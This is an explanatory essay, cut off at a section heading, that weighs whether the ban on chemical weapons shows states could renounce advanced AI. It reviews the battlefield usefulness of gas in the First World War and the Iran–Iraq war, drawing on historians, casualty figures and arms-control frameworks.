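# The low military usefulness of chemical weapons and the expected strategic value of advanced AI

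## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Chemical weapons are munitions that injure or kill people with toxic chemicals. Armies first used them on a large scale in the First World War. A 1925 treaty banned the use of poison gas in war, and a 1993 treaty requires members to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015), a law article on autonomous weapons, rated the resulting ban one of the more effective weapon bans and noted that campaigners against autonomous weapons cite it as a precedent.

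The same precedent is relevant to the larger question of whether states could agree to do without advanced AI. "Advanced AI" here means general-purpose AI at or beyond the 2026 frontier, including systems that would outperform people at most intellectual work. One sceptical answer is as follows.

1. The great powers found chemical weapons to be of marginal military use.
2. That is part of the reason why they banned them.
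3. States expect large economic and military gains from advanced AI.
4. So the chemical ban is weak evidence that states would renounce advanced AI.

To renounce a technology is to give it up entirely, as opposed to limiting its quantity or use. The conclusion is only about what can be learned from the ban on chemical weapons. If gas was of marginal use, states would have banned it whether they can give up only weapons that do little for them or can also give up weapons they value. The ban fits both possibilities equally well, so it can't show which is true. States might still renounce advanced AI, but the grounds for expecting it would have to come from somewhere else.

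Scholars disagree most about the second premise. Crootof herself objects that chemical weapons have proved useful in many situations and that the ban has held anyway. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue similarly in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that far more states would use gas if only military value counted. The main alternative explanations for states' restraint are an ancient revulsion against poison and fear of retaliation in kind. An army may find gas disappointing but give it up for one of these reasons, so the first premise can be true even if the second is false.

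The argument also depends heavily on the word "part". If low usefulness only made the ban easier, the ban is still of some use as a precedent. But if states only ever ban what they do not need, it is no precedent at all for banning something valuable, and such a ban looks hopeless. The second reading makes the argument far stronger but much harder to defend.

The third premise is about expectations, so it can hold even if the gains never arrive. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states may be reluctant to give up a capability whose military value they do not yet know. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, similarly gave uncertainty about how effective such weapons would be as a leading reason to expect states to refuse a treaty on them.

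### Chemical weapons and the three agreements

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2018) divides chemical agents into five classes. Choking agents, such as chlorine, injure the lungs and cause them to fill with fluid. Blister agents, such as mustard gas, burn the skin, eyes and airways, and wound many more people than they kill. Blood agents, such as cyanide, stop the body's tissues from using oxygen. Nerve agents cause seizures and paralyse the muscles. Riot-control agents, such as CS tear gas, irritate the senses or briefly disable people.

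Governments have made three main agreements about chemical weapons, giving up something different in each. The first was the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed at The Hague in July 1899. It banned the use of projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The wording did not cover gas from any other source, and Germany relied on this in 1915 when its troops released chlorine from canisters. The ban applied only in wars between the contracting powers and lapsed once an outsider joined the fighting. Britain did not accede to the declaration until August 1907, when its minister at The Hague delivered the note of accession (UK Foreign Office, 1907).

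The second agreement was the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), or Geneva Protocol. It closed the gap over canisters by prohibiting the use in war of all such gases and of "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", however they were delivered. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a study of how the treaty came about, treats that phrase as a definition of chemical weapons as people then understood them. The parties also extended the prohibition to bacteriological warfare. But the Protocol did not prohibit making or holding gas, and it provided for no inspections. The parties bound themselves only towards one another, and many declared on ratification that they would no longer feel bound if an enemy used gas against them. In effect, they had given up only the first use of gas against each other. All the major powers had stocks of chemical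 weapons when the Second World War began.

Full renunciation came only with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and has been in force since 1997. According to a fact sheet by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), members undertake never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, to prepare for their use, or to help anyone else do these things. They must destroy any chemical weapons they have. They may not use riot-control agents as a method of warfare, although their police may use them to control crowds.

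Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide by the OPCW, the body that carries out the treaty. A state may still hold a toxic chemical if the type and quantity fit a peaceful use, so members kept their chemical industries.

These differences complicate the second premise, because "the ban" could mean any of the three, and an explanation that fits one may not fit another. In 1899 hardly any army had tried gas in battle, so a record of poor results cannot explain that promise. In 1925 governments had one great war to learn from, and they gave up rather little. By 1993 they were giving up whole arsenals, and the strongest of them had nuclear weapons and much better conventional ones.

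### What it would mean to renounce advanced AI

Most scholarship on AI arms control concerns particular military uses, such as autonomous weapons. Renouncing advanced AI would instead rule out systems above some level of ability, while leaving existing AI in place. The most capable of these would be superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which have many uses. They conclude that a pledge of "no AI" would be less clear than "no gas", and would resemble a pledge by nineteenth-century states not to industrialise. Their comparison concerns a ban on all military AI, so it applies less to a ban on only the most capable systems. That narrower ban would still need a line that everyone could recognise. It would also require states to give up more in peacetime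 than the CWC did, because a single general-purpose system can serve a hospital, a bank and an army, and a state that gave it up would lose all of these uses.

### Military utility and value over replacement

Military utility is how much a weapon improves a state's chance of reaching its war aims, after accounting for the weapon's costs and drawbacks. A weapon can cause heavy casualties and still have little utility if it hampers the army that uses it or provokes a response that cancels the gain.

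Value over replacement is narrower. It is how much better a weapon does a job than the best alternative the same army already has. For example, Britain made plans against a German invasion in the Second World War. Gas would certainly have harmed troops landing on a beach, but Scharre and Lamberth recount that the planners thought explosive bombs would be more effective there. The planners meant to use gas against ports in enemy hands, where the dockworkers would have had less protection. So gas had no value over replacement on the beach, despite the harm it could do, but it may have had some at the ports. A weapon's value over replacement depends on the particular job and opponent.

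Writers on weapons law use the same idea without naming it. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, observes that gas and fire can both reach defenders inside fortifications. He judges gas far inferior because it lingers, costs more, acts slowly and may blow back on friendly troops. States have kept incendiary weapons for use against soldiers despite long campaigns against these weapons. In Crootof's example, governments could agree to forgo lasers that blind permanently because lasers that dazzle temporarily serve the same purpose.

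For advanced AI, the replacement is whatever a state could achieve with its own experts and less capable AI. The third premise is, in effect, that governments expect to achieve much more with advanced AI.

### What makes a weapon easy or hard to ban

Watts and Crootof each studied past attempts to ban weapons, from the medieval crossbow to the blinding laser, to find traits that separate the successes from the failures. Watts identified six. He puts effectiveness first and divides it into access (whether a weapon reaches enemies that others cannot) and dominance (whether it can win battles or wars). Weapons that armies have already deployed widely tend to be hard to ban. Weapons are easier to regulate if they cause wounds that ordinary field medicine can't treat, or if they have become notorious with the public. Novelty has sometimes helped bans and sometimes hindered them. The remaining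 trait is disruptiveness, the power to upset an existing military or social order, and he finds that attempts to suppress disruptive weapons have nearly always failed.

Crootof's list has eight entries and covers only outright bans. Two concern the harm a weapon does, which includes whether it causes needless suffering and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. Another two concern its usefulness, based on whether it is ineffective and whether other means can achieve the same objective. The other four are more about politics and drafting. A ban is more likely to succeed if its wording is clear and narrow, it builds on an earlier rule, the public and campaigning groups care about it, and enough states commit to it, including those that make or use the weapon.

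Scharre and Lamberth built on both lists and sorted the factors under two headings, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness. Military value is high if the weapon is effective, does something no other weapon can do, or gives a decisive advantage in battle. Horribleness covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects, and the danger that the weapon will destabilise a crisis or upset the political order. Each government weighs its wish to keep the weapon against its wish that rivals not have it, because a mutual ban would require all of them to give it up.

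Feasibility means whether restraint would last once states wanted it. States need a clear line between what they may and may not do, and "no gas" is about as clear as a rule can be. They must also be able to keep to the agreement. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the study, Lamberth and Scharre cite the rule that submarines must surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which was hard to follow because it exposed the submarines to even lightly armed vessels. Each state has to be able to verify that the others comply, through inspectors or its own intelligence services. The odds are better when fewer states need to agree. Arms control is most likely to succeed when desirability and feasibility are both high.

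The two headings matter because the sceptical argument's premises deal almost entirely with military value. Feasibility could have made gas easy to ban, whatever armies thought of it. Advanced AI could prove hard to ban, even if governments came to think it more dangerous than useful, because nobody can agree on a definition or check on a rival.

Watts treats a weapon's disruptiveness as a sign that a ban will fail, while Scharre and Lamberth count it among the reasons for wanting one. Both can be right, since established powers often want to suppress a disruptive weapon but seldom succeed. For example, the medieval Church condemned the crossbow, but it was in widespread use within decades.

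There is more agreement about effectiveness. Scharre and Lamberth call military value the most important influence on whether states desire arms control, and they report that Watts and Crootof both consider effectiveness arguably the most important factor. Their own claims are a little weaker. Watts writes that it "may be" the most important, and concedes that politics, culture or religion can outweigh any property of the weapon itself. Crootof declines to weigh her factors against one another and calls state commitment the best indicator of success. She does say that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and did what nothing else could at the time. This supports the sceptic's pessimism about valuable technologies, but it does not show that other bans succeeded because the weapons were useless.

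Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. They illustrate this by contrasting chemical weapons with nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive and which states have kept. Yet they call it "oversimplified" to conclude that no weapon with military value can be banned. Governments have at times given up real military value to make war less horrible, particularly when they feared that an enemy would retaliate in kind.

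Another reason these frameworks shouldn't decide the second premise is that Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth all drew their rules partly from the chemical ban, so using those rules to explain the ban would be circular. The premise needs separate evidence about what gas did on the battlefield and what the governments that gave it up believed it could do for them.

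## How useful were chemical weapons against soldiers who could protect themselves?

Most of the evidence comes from the First World War, the only war in which great powers used gas against one another on a large scale. *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection* (Meselson, 1990) puts the amount of chemical agents used at about 100,000 tons, and *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008) puts production at more than 124,000 tons. Armies used more gas every year, from under 4,000 tons in 1915 to about 65,000 in 1918. Gas was still a small part of the war's firepower. *The Gas War, 1915–1918* (Spiers, 2017) puts the high explosive used at 2 million tons, which works out at 16 to 20 tons for every ton of gas.

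### Ypres and Loos

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German troops released about 150 tons of chlorine towards trenches held by French and Algerian soldiers, who had no protection against it. The defenders panicked and fled. The Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners, 51 guns, and ground they held for two and a half years, but they didn't break through. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German chief of staff, had meant the attack mainly to hide troop movements to the Eastern Front, and he had no reserves ready to exploit it. On 24 April, Canadian soldiers with improvised protection limited the Germans to a small gain in a second gas attack. Four more gas attacks in May failed to drive the Allies from the area.

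Accounts of the first attack differ widely on the death toll. *Proliferation of Chemical Warfare* (Weekly, 1988), an article by a US Army colonel, gives 5,000 French dead and 10,000 wounded, and another 5,000 dead in the later attack on the Canadians. Fitzgerald gives just over 1,000 dead and about 4,000 wounded for the first day, so Weekly's death toll for that day is almost five times higher. The higher numbers probably come from wartime propaganda. A commentary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Britain multiplied its casualty figures for the first attack by five for dramatic effect, while it was trying to draw the United States into the war.

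Soldiers on the Western Front were never again so vulnerable to gas. The first British mask, a treated cotton pad, gave only limited protection against chlorine, so Harold Hartley, a British officer who later wrote about the gas war, exaggerated when he claimed that "within three weeks we were protected". In June, the army issued 2.5 million treated flannel hoods, which worked much better than the pads. According to Meselson, the military historian Basil Liddell Hart concluded that gas had a chance to achieve something when it was new, but not once armies had effective defences.

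The British first used gas on 25 September 1915, at the battle of Loos in northern France. Douglas Haig, who commanded the British First Army, expected decisive results from the gas and wrote that the attack should not go ahead without it. Charles Foulkes, who commanded the gas troops, noted in his diary that the wind was almost calm and very unfavourable, but that the battle could not be postponed. On the right of the attack, the gas helped two divisions advance. Elsewhere it drifted around the British trenches. In the first three days, the army's own gas injured 2,639 British soldiers and killed seven of them. The British had 59,000 casualties over three weeks and did not break through.

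Spiers points out that no other weapon produced a breakthrough in 1915 either, so Loos is weak evidence that gas was worse than the alternatives. But Loos does show that an army releasing gas depended on the weather and could gas its own soldiers, drawbacks that shells had to a lesser degree.

### What the casualty figures count

Published totals of gas casualties in the war differ by a factor of nearly three, mostly because their compilers counted different things. Meselson estimates that gas caused about 3% of the 15 million casualties on the Western Front, or roughly 450,000. Weekly gives nearly 1.3 million, but this covers the armies of the seven main belligerents on all fronts, including the Russian front. Mattox (*The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*) and Fitzgerald give about the same number as Weekly.

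Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, puts the number of victims in the whole war at about half a million. If Meselson's figure for the Western Front is right, almost none of them were on the Eastern Front. Historians still dispute the number of Russian casualties, which probably explains much of the gap between Jones's estimate and the figure of 1.3 million.

The lower estimates of total gas casualties are probably too low, judging by national figures. Weekly puts British gas casualties at about 20,000 before the Germans introduced mustard gas in July 1917 and more than 160,000 afterwards. The Americans recorded about 75,000. Historians' totals for the French are 130,000 (Lepick) and 182,000 (Marc), and the French army's own numbers before 1918 were estimates. These three armies together had between 385,000 and 437,000 gas casualties. Meselson's total would leave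 at most 65,000 for the Germans and everyone else on the Western Front, which seems too few. But even if the true total for the Western Front was 50% higher than Meselson's, gas caused less than 5% of the casualties there.

Few of the soldiers gassed on the Western Front died. The Cato Institute puts their death rate at 2% or 3% and says that conventional wounds were 10 to 12 times more likely to kill. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Poison Gas One of Most Humane Weapons of War*, the US Surgeon General found that 1.87% of American gas casualties had died, compared with 23.1% of American soldiers with shell or bullet wounds.

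The death rate was higher for the war as a whole. Fitzgerald counts about 90,000 deaths among 1.3 million casualties, or 7%. Russian troops probably account for much of the difference, because they went without effective masks for longer. Vladimir Ipatieff, a chemist who led Russia's wartime chemical work, claimed that the first large German gas attack on the Eastern Front poisoned 7,000 or 8,000 men in one night and killed most of them.

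Masks explain only part of the low death rate in the West. British army doctors studied five German gas-cloud attacks between December 1915 and August 1916 and found that 24% of the casualties had died. From July 1917 to the end of the war, British casualty clearing stations admitted 160,970 gas casualties, of whom 1,859, just over 1%, died. Masks improved between the two periods, but the gas also changed. The earlier clouds contained the choking agents chlorine and phosgene. Most of the later casualties were caused by mustard gas, which is less often fatal. The later figure also leaves out men who died before they reached a clearing station.

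A weapon that rarely kills can still be useful. An army loses a wounded soldier for as long as he needs treatment, and British mustard gas casualties took 46 days on average to recover. Harry Gilchrist, the colonel who wrote the US Army's official comparison of casualties in 1928, argued that wounding an enemy was worth more than killing him. Mattox reports that Gilchrist estimated it took four or five others to look after each wounded man.

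### Gas shells against high explosive

The total number of gas casualties is a poor measure of value over replacement, because armies could have fired something else instead. It is more useful to compare a gas shell with an ordinary one. Meselson used German ammunition purchase records and British casualty records for 1917 and 1918, and found that gas shells and high-explosive shells caused about the same number of casualties per shell.

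American records make gas look much more effective, attributing 27% of all American battle casualties to it. The Americans did most of their fighting in 1918, when gas was most common, so a high share is to be expected. But Meselson also cites a 1926 study by the US Army's Medical Department, which concluded that most of the soldiers recorded as gas casualties had faked or exaggerated their injuries to avoid duty. If so, the American figure overstates the harm gas did.

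The historian Bret Devereaux says in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, a 2020 essay on his military history blog ACOUP, that casualty figures for First World War artillery show high explosive was clearly more effective than mustard gas, ton for ton. He doesn't give the figures, and Meselson's evidence supports the view that the two were equally effective. Even then, gas would have had almost no advantage over the high explosive it replaced as a way of causing casualties.

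Gas also caused far fewer casualties than its toxicity might suggest. A period article republished by Old Magazine Articles quotes J. E. Mills of the US Chemical Warfare Service, who calculated that a ton of mustard gas could in theory kill 45 million people. He said a ton had caused about 29 casualties at the front, including one death. Mills wanted to persuade readers that gas was humane, so he had a reason to stress how seldom it killed.

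### Mustard gas and the dispute over results

For a time, only Germany had mustard gas, the war's most effective chemical weapon. Mustard gas burns the skin, so a mask alone no longer gave full protection. Its effects take hours to appear, and contaminated ground can stay dangerous for days. In the three weeks after Germany introduced it, the British had 14,276 gas casualties and nearly 500 deaths. Meselson says the German monopoly ended in the last weeks of the war, when French supplies arrived, but Spiers says the French had mustard gas shells by March 1918 and the British by September. The monopoly therefore lasted at least eight months and perhaps more than a year.

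This is the closest the war came to an experiment in which only one side had the better gas. Meselson concludes that the one-sided use of mustard gas had no evident effect on the course of battle. To explain this, he cites a 1959 study that the Operations Research Office at Johns Hopkins University did for the US Army. The study found that armies had used gas mainly against troops in fixed positions. When soldiers left their trenches to attack, machine guns and artillery stopped them. Masks protected the attackers from most gases, and mustard gas acted too slowly to halt an advance, so armies could gas large numbers of men in trenches without coming closer to winning.

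The lack of an evident effect doesn't prove that gas had no effect. Germany was on the defensive for much of the second half of 1917, and if gas helped the Germans hold a line, that wouldn't show on a map. Senior Allied officers thought they were at a disadvantage. In April 1918 Henry Rawlinson, a British general, reported 1,400 men gassed in one area and asked Winston Churchill, then minister of munitions, when British mustard gas shells would arrive. He added that morale was suffering because the enemy had the gas and his own men didn't.

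The official British history concluded that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose". James Edmonds, its chief author, published that judgement in 1947, after the main European armies had fought a second world war without using gas against one another. The judgement contradicted much of what he had written earlier.

Spiers argues that gas was no war winner but was hardly a failure. His best evidence is that by the end of the war, gas shells made up about half of German artillery ammunition, 35% of French, 25% of British and 20% of American, and all these armies planned to use more in 1919. They wanted gas mostly for harassment. Gunners fired more slowly in masks, and troops who had to wear them for hours became exhausted. Spiers also objects to comparisons with the tank, which many historians treat as the successful invention. The British sent 414 tanks into battle at Amiens on 8 August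 1918, and four days later only six could continue.

Other historians also give gas a supporting role. Sheffield (2021), in *Gas Warfare in the First World War*, ranks it well behind artillery as a means of destruction but thinks it played a significant part in the Allied victory. A Wilson Quarterly review of a book by the historian Albert Palazzo credits him with showing that gas was part of a new British doctrine of combined arms, in which different weapons support one another.

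Meselson and Spiers disagree less than they seem to, because Meselson asks whether gas changed the outcome of battles, while Spiers asks whether commanders had good reason to fire it. Gas could be a sensible addition to a bombardment even if an army could do without it. The growing orders for gas shells are evidence against the idea that soldiers had given up on gas by 1918. But those orders date from a time when armies on both sides were dug in and had no good protection for the skin.

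### Masks, suits and their price

By January 1917 every British soldier had the small box respirator, a mask connected by a tube to a filter. It protected against most of the gases used in the war, but many soldiers were gassed because they weren't wearing it. After German mustard gas bombardments in March 1918, a British medical officer interviewed 384 casualties. Nearly 15% said they had not worn a mask during the shelling, and 44% said they had taken it off at intervals, in some cases because they had to give orders, use a telephone or aim a gun. Meselson attributes most British and American mustard gas casualties to men failing to put their masks on or removing them too soon. The protective clothing of the time was poor, and few soldiers had any.

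Later armies added suits, gloves and overboots. Meselson's assessment depends on whether soldiers have this equipment. He accepts that against unprotected soldiers, gas can do as well as the same weight of high explosive or better, and much better against men in foxholes, who are sheltered from fragments. He judges explosives more effective against soldiers with a mask and suit. A modern set gives almost complete protection against all known agents, while nothing a soldier can wear protects nearly as well against blast, fragments or fire. An army that fires gas at protected troops therefore wastes transport, guns and aircraft that could have delivered explosives. Gas also cannot destroy tanks, artillery or buildings.

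Protection is also cheap. Devereaux priced an up-to-date American gas mask with filters at about $270 and a protective suit at around $200, compared with about $700 for a soldier's rifle. Allowing $500 to $600 per soldier, or $50 million to $60 million for 100,000 soldiers, he argues that a rich army can make an enemy's chemical arsenal almost useless for a trivial part of its budget. His estimate leaves out training and spare suits. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, replacement suits were so scarce during the 1991 Gulf War that commanders let troops wear suits beyond the period for which they gave full protection.

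Masks can protect civilians too. Britain had issued more than 38 million to its population by 1939, according to Weekly. J. B. S. Haldane, a British biologist who advised on chemical warfare, told American military representatives in 1940 that gas was unlikely to replace explosives in the bombing of London, because people had masks and would soon learn to protect themselves.

Gas has little value to a strong army mainly because this defence is cheap and nearly complete. Few other weapons can be countered this way. Whether a state could defend itself as easily against a rival's lead in AI is a separate question. Even against gas, the defence may not keep its advantage. GAO's *Chemical Warfare*, a 1986 report by the auditing agency of the US Congress, noted that the Soviet Union might have new agents that would defeat American protective equipment.

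Meselson supports his assessment with the later history of gas. It appeared in only a few of the roughly 200 wars between 1918 and 1990, and he says that in every case the victims initially lacked masks. He names Ethiopia, China, Yemen and the Iran-Iraq War. He also notes that almost all modern armies have masks, but few have bothered to acquire chemical weapons.

Armies without masks usually had no gas of their own either, so attackers may have chosen them because they were unlikely to retaliate in kind. Weekly says that Japan could test gas in battle against the Chinese without fearing such retaliation. The list of victims can't show whether attackers chose them for this reason or because gas would work on them.

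### The burden of protection

Masks and suits have drawbacks. Arthur Hanbury-Sparrow, a British officer in the First World War, wrote that a man in a mask had the mentality of "a wide-awake vegetable". A German commander who faced British gas shells at Arras in 1917 reported that respirators protected his men completely, but that wearing them for many hours greatly weakened their ability to fight. The gas also harmed his horses, so ammunition arrived late and he could not withdraw his guns in time.

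US Army studies in the 1960s concluded that gas caused fewer casualties than conventional weapons among protected and trained troops. According to Meselson, supporters of chemical weapons then needed a new rationale, and their main argument became that gas would slow the enemy down. An enemy who had to fight in protective gear for fear of gas would move and react more slowly. On this view, gas could be useful without injuring anyone, and the threat of it might be enough.

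Meselson agrees that masks and gloves interfere with sight, speech and the use of the hands, but he considers these effects minimal in most situations. Heat is a more serious problem, because the suit prevents the body from cooling itself. Wearing the full American outfit over a normal uniform is like adding 10 degrees Fahrenheit (about 6 degrees Celsius) to the temperature. In hot weather, soldiers risk collapse from heat exhaustion unless they avoid hard work, rest often or open their suits. Crews of vehicles with cooled and filtered air largely avoid this problem.

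In 1975 the BDM Corporation, a defence contractor, tried to measure the burden of protective gear in a large computer-modelling study for the US Department of Defense. The model predicted that the gear would severely reduce the effectiveness of military units. But BDM conceded in its final report that no troop test or field experiment then available supported such a severe loss. Meselson treats this as a striking example of why models are a poor guide to what gas can do against protected forces.

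He puts more trust in field exercises, in which units carry out simulated combat in protective gear. In these exercises, the gear seriously hampered soldiers who did long, strenuous work on foot in hot weather, and units with poor training or motivation. In cool or temperate weather, he reports, units with basic training completed their missions almost as well as without the gear, even in sustained operations. Troops in Europe routinely trained for several days at or near full protection.

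Other trials found larger losses. Munro, Rauch and colleagues (1987) tested 48 M1 tank crewmen in a temperate climate, simulating a 72-hour operation in a contaminated area, and more than half withdrew voluntarily before the end. In *The Impact of Chemical Protective Clothing on Military Operational Performance*, Headley, Hudgens and Cunningham (1997) summarised three US Army research programmes and concluded that the clothing limits dexterity, mobility, communication, command and endurance. According to the 1986 GAO report, Pentagon assessments similarly concluded that most American forces could survive a first chemical attack but would perform worse in their protective gear.

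A year after his conference paper, Meselson (1991) described the evidence as more mixed. He wrote that the effects reported from field exercises ranged from minor to very major, and he listed training, morale, weather, methods of measurement and possible reporting bias among the likely causes of this variation. His earlier statement that trained troops lose little in temperate weather is therefore too strong as a general rule. Heat strain in protective suits is still a problem, and a U.S. Army (2026) article describes continuing research on it, with volunteers in climate chambers and mathematical models that date back to 1985.

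The tank trial is also an imperfect guide to performance in battle. A crewman can safely give up during an experiment, but a soldier in a contaminated area has a strong reason to keep his mask on, so fewer might give up in war than withdrew from the trial. On the other hand, no experiment can reproduce the fear of a real gas attack.

These trials also measure only what the defender loses. Whether gas is worth using also depends on what the attacker gives up, and Meselson shows how this can change the answer. The US military once argued for a chemical bomb called Bigeye as a way to keep enemy airfields closed. Explosives would damage the runways, and contamination would then force the repair crews to work in suits. But the attacker would have to risk expensive aircraft over heavily defended airfields to deliver the bombs. The defender could make up for the slower work by assigning more labourers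 and equipment, which were cheap and plentiful on his own territory. Meselson judged the exchange highly questionable and thought it might sometimes favour the defender.

If the enemy also has gas, the attacker's own troops must be ready to wear the same protective equipment. The threat of gas is then more useful to the side that suffers less from being slowed down. It might suit an army defending prepared positions in a hot country better than one that relies on rapid attack.

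### Fast-moving and static armies

Devereaux's explanation centres on speed. He borrows the idea of the "modern system" from the political scientist Stephen Biddle's 2004 book *Military Power*. The term describes methods that armies developed in the First World War and refined in the Second to survive modern firepower. Defenders rely on concealment and cover instead of fixed lines of trenches. Some attacking units pin the enemy down with fire while others move around him. Small units have to act on their own judgement, which requires well-trained soldiers and junior officers whom their superiors trust. In Devereaux's broader version, attackers aim to move faster than the defender can organise a response, until the defence collapses.

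Gas is poorly suited to this way of fighting. Agents that last for days contaminate ground that the attacker wants to cross. Agents that disperse quickly avoid this problem, but Devereaux considers them expensive and hard to store. A modern opponent will also have masks, suits and vehicles that keep gas out.

Casualty records from 1918 support part of this argument. Joseph Toubert, a French army medical officer, compared periods of movement with periods of stalemate for one group of French armies. When the troops retreated quickly before the German offensives of March and June, gas caused only 3% and 8% of their casualties. The share was 40% in April and May, when the fighting near Kemmel in Belgium temporarily stalled. Toubert did not control for how much gas the Germans fired in each period, but the difference is very large.

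The same year also provides a counterexample. German armies fired enormous quantities of gas before and during their spring offensive, in which they broke through the British lines. That autumn, the British bombarded the Hindenburg Line, the main German defensive position, with 750,000 shells, about 30,000 of which contained mustard gas. Gas could help armies open an attack on prepared defences even as they were learning to fight in the new way. Devereaux's claim is more convincing once the front begins to move, and for enemies who do not stay in fixed positions.

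Gas would still work against an army that cannot fight in the modern way, but Devereaux argues that a modern army doesn't need it to beat such an opponent. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had 292 soldiers killed in action, while an estimated 25,000 or more Iraqis died. Gas could hardly have improved on what the coalition achieved with conventional weapons.

He expects gas to be most useful when two static armies fight each other. Static armies, in his sense, fall back on trenches and sieges because they lack the equipment or training to manoeuvre, or because their rulers fear a coup and won't let junior officers act independently. Such an army may struggle to supply enough rifles and ammunition, let alone masks and suits for everyone. It may also lack the discipline to put them on in time. Iraq, which used gas against Iran in the 1980s, is one of his two main examples.

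The other is the Syrian civil war, where government forces used gas mostly against besieged civilians who had no protection. Devereaux observes that the government had few modern bombs and too few capable soldiers to storm a city. Its alternative to gas was often a barrel packed with explosives, nails and scrap metal. Gas was therefore worth more to it than to a strong army. The fighting in Aleppo lasted four years. In 2004, American, British and Iraqi troops took less than two months to defeat the defenders of Fallujah, a smaller city in Iraq, without using lethal gas.

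## Did chemical weapons decide the end of the Iran–Iraq War?

Iraq used gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians for much of the 1980–1988 war. Devereaux, who argues on ACOUP that modern armies have little use for gas, calls Iraq's attacks under Saddam Hussein the biggest burst of chemical warfare since the First World War. Iran had resisted a ceasefire for a year but accepted it in July 1988, after Iraq won a series of battles in which it used gas heavily. Asadzade (2024), in *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*, accepts that gas has rarely changed the course of a war but thinks it was "arguably decisive" in this one. If he is right, there is at least one major exception to the claim that gas has little military use.

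### Experiments and mass attacks, 1980 to 1986

Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. Saddam expected to win in five days, according to the Wilson Center's *Part II*, an article on the history of Iran's chemical weapons programme. The invasion soon stalled, and by June 1982 Iran had recovered almost all of its territory. Iran refused Iraq's offer of a ceasefire and was on the offensive for most of the next five years. Iraq had better weapons, but Iran had more men, many of them volunteers, and sent them against the Iraqi lines in mass infantry attacks.

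Iraq's early use of gas was sporadic and consisted mostly of CS tear gas. A declassified American study of the war, GulfLINK's *Task Force V Lessons Learned* (1996), credits tear gas with throwing one Iranian operation into disorder in 1982, because it took the attackers by surprise. (GulfLINK is a US Defense Department archive.)

Iraq began using mustard gas in the summer of 1983 to counter Iran's mass attacks. Its first attempt failed when Iraqi troops, counterattacking up a slope toward a mountain top held by the Iranians, ran into their own gas. In November Iraq used much more of it near Penjwin in northern Iraq. The CIA's *Iran-Iraq* (1986), an intelligence assessment, puts Iranian casualties at several hundred and judges that the gas was instrumental in stopping the attack.

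Iraq's clearest success with chemical weapons came in February 1984, when Iranian troops crossed the Hawizah marshes to cut the road between Basra and Baghdad. According to the American study on GulfLINK, Iraq used mustard gas to cut the leading Iranian units off from almost all supplies by land. When the Iraqis counterattacked, the Iranian soldiers they met had no ammunition and had not eaten for several days. In March Iraq used tabun, in what the CIA believed was the first use of a nerve agent in a conventional battle.

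These results did not last. In early 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Persian Gulf, and threatened Basra. Iraq responded with what the CIA estimated was more than 100 tons of chemical agents and caused about 8,000 casualties, but it neither stopped the advance nor retook the ground. The CIA blamed poor Iraqi tactics, the loss of surprise, better Iranian preparation and possible faults in the weapons. Rain also weakened the gas, and Iran tended to win its battles in the rainy season. In November 1986 the agency doubted that chemical weapons would be a major factor in deciding the war.

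### Cities and the offensives of 1988

Asadzade writes that Iraq began to target civilians with gas in 1987 because Iranian troops were by then better protected against it. In June 1987 Iraqi aircraft bombed the Iranian town of Sardasht with mustard gas, killing 130 people and injuring 8,000. In March 1988 Iraq used chemical weapons on Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq, while the two armies were fighting in the surrounding area. It was the largest chemical attack on civilians in history, and by most estimates it killed 4,000 to 5,000 people. The attack was part of a campaign against Kurdish rebels who had sided with Iran.

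American officials alleged at the time that Iranian gas had caused some of the deaths at Halabja. *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, a series on the chemical disarmament website The Trench, suggests the charge was based on conjecture. US intelligence officers attributed most of the deaths to a chemical agent they believed Iraq had never used, and inferred that it must have come from Iran.

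Iraq was also acquiring missiles that could reach Iran's large cities. The range of its missiles grew from 70 kilometres at the start of the war to as much as 650 by 1987. From February 1988 it fired 164 of the longer-range missiles at Tehran and other cities. All carried ordinary explosives, but Iranians could now imagine a chemical attack on the capital.

The land war then turned in Iraq's favour. Iraq retook the Faw peninsula in about 36 hours in April 1988, and by July it had driven Iranian forces out of nearly all the Iraqi territory they had captured. *Iraqis’ Use of Poison Gas Stirs Fears of Proliferation*, a Los Angeles Times report from August 1988, cites military sources who said that Iraq had used gas liberally in four of these attacks: at Faw, Shalamcheh, the Majnoon islands and Zubaidat. Iran announced on 18 July that it accepted the Security Council's ceasefire terms. Iraq kept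 attacking for some weeks, and according to IranWire it also gassed civilians in the Iranian town of Oshnavieh. The fighting ended in August.

### How many Iranians did gas kill and injure?

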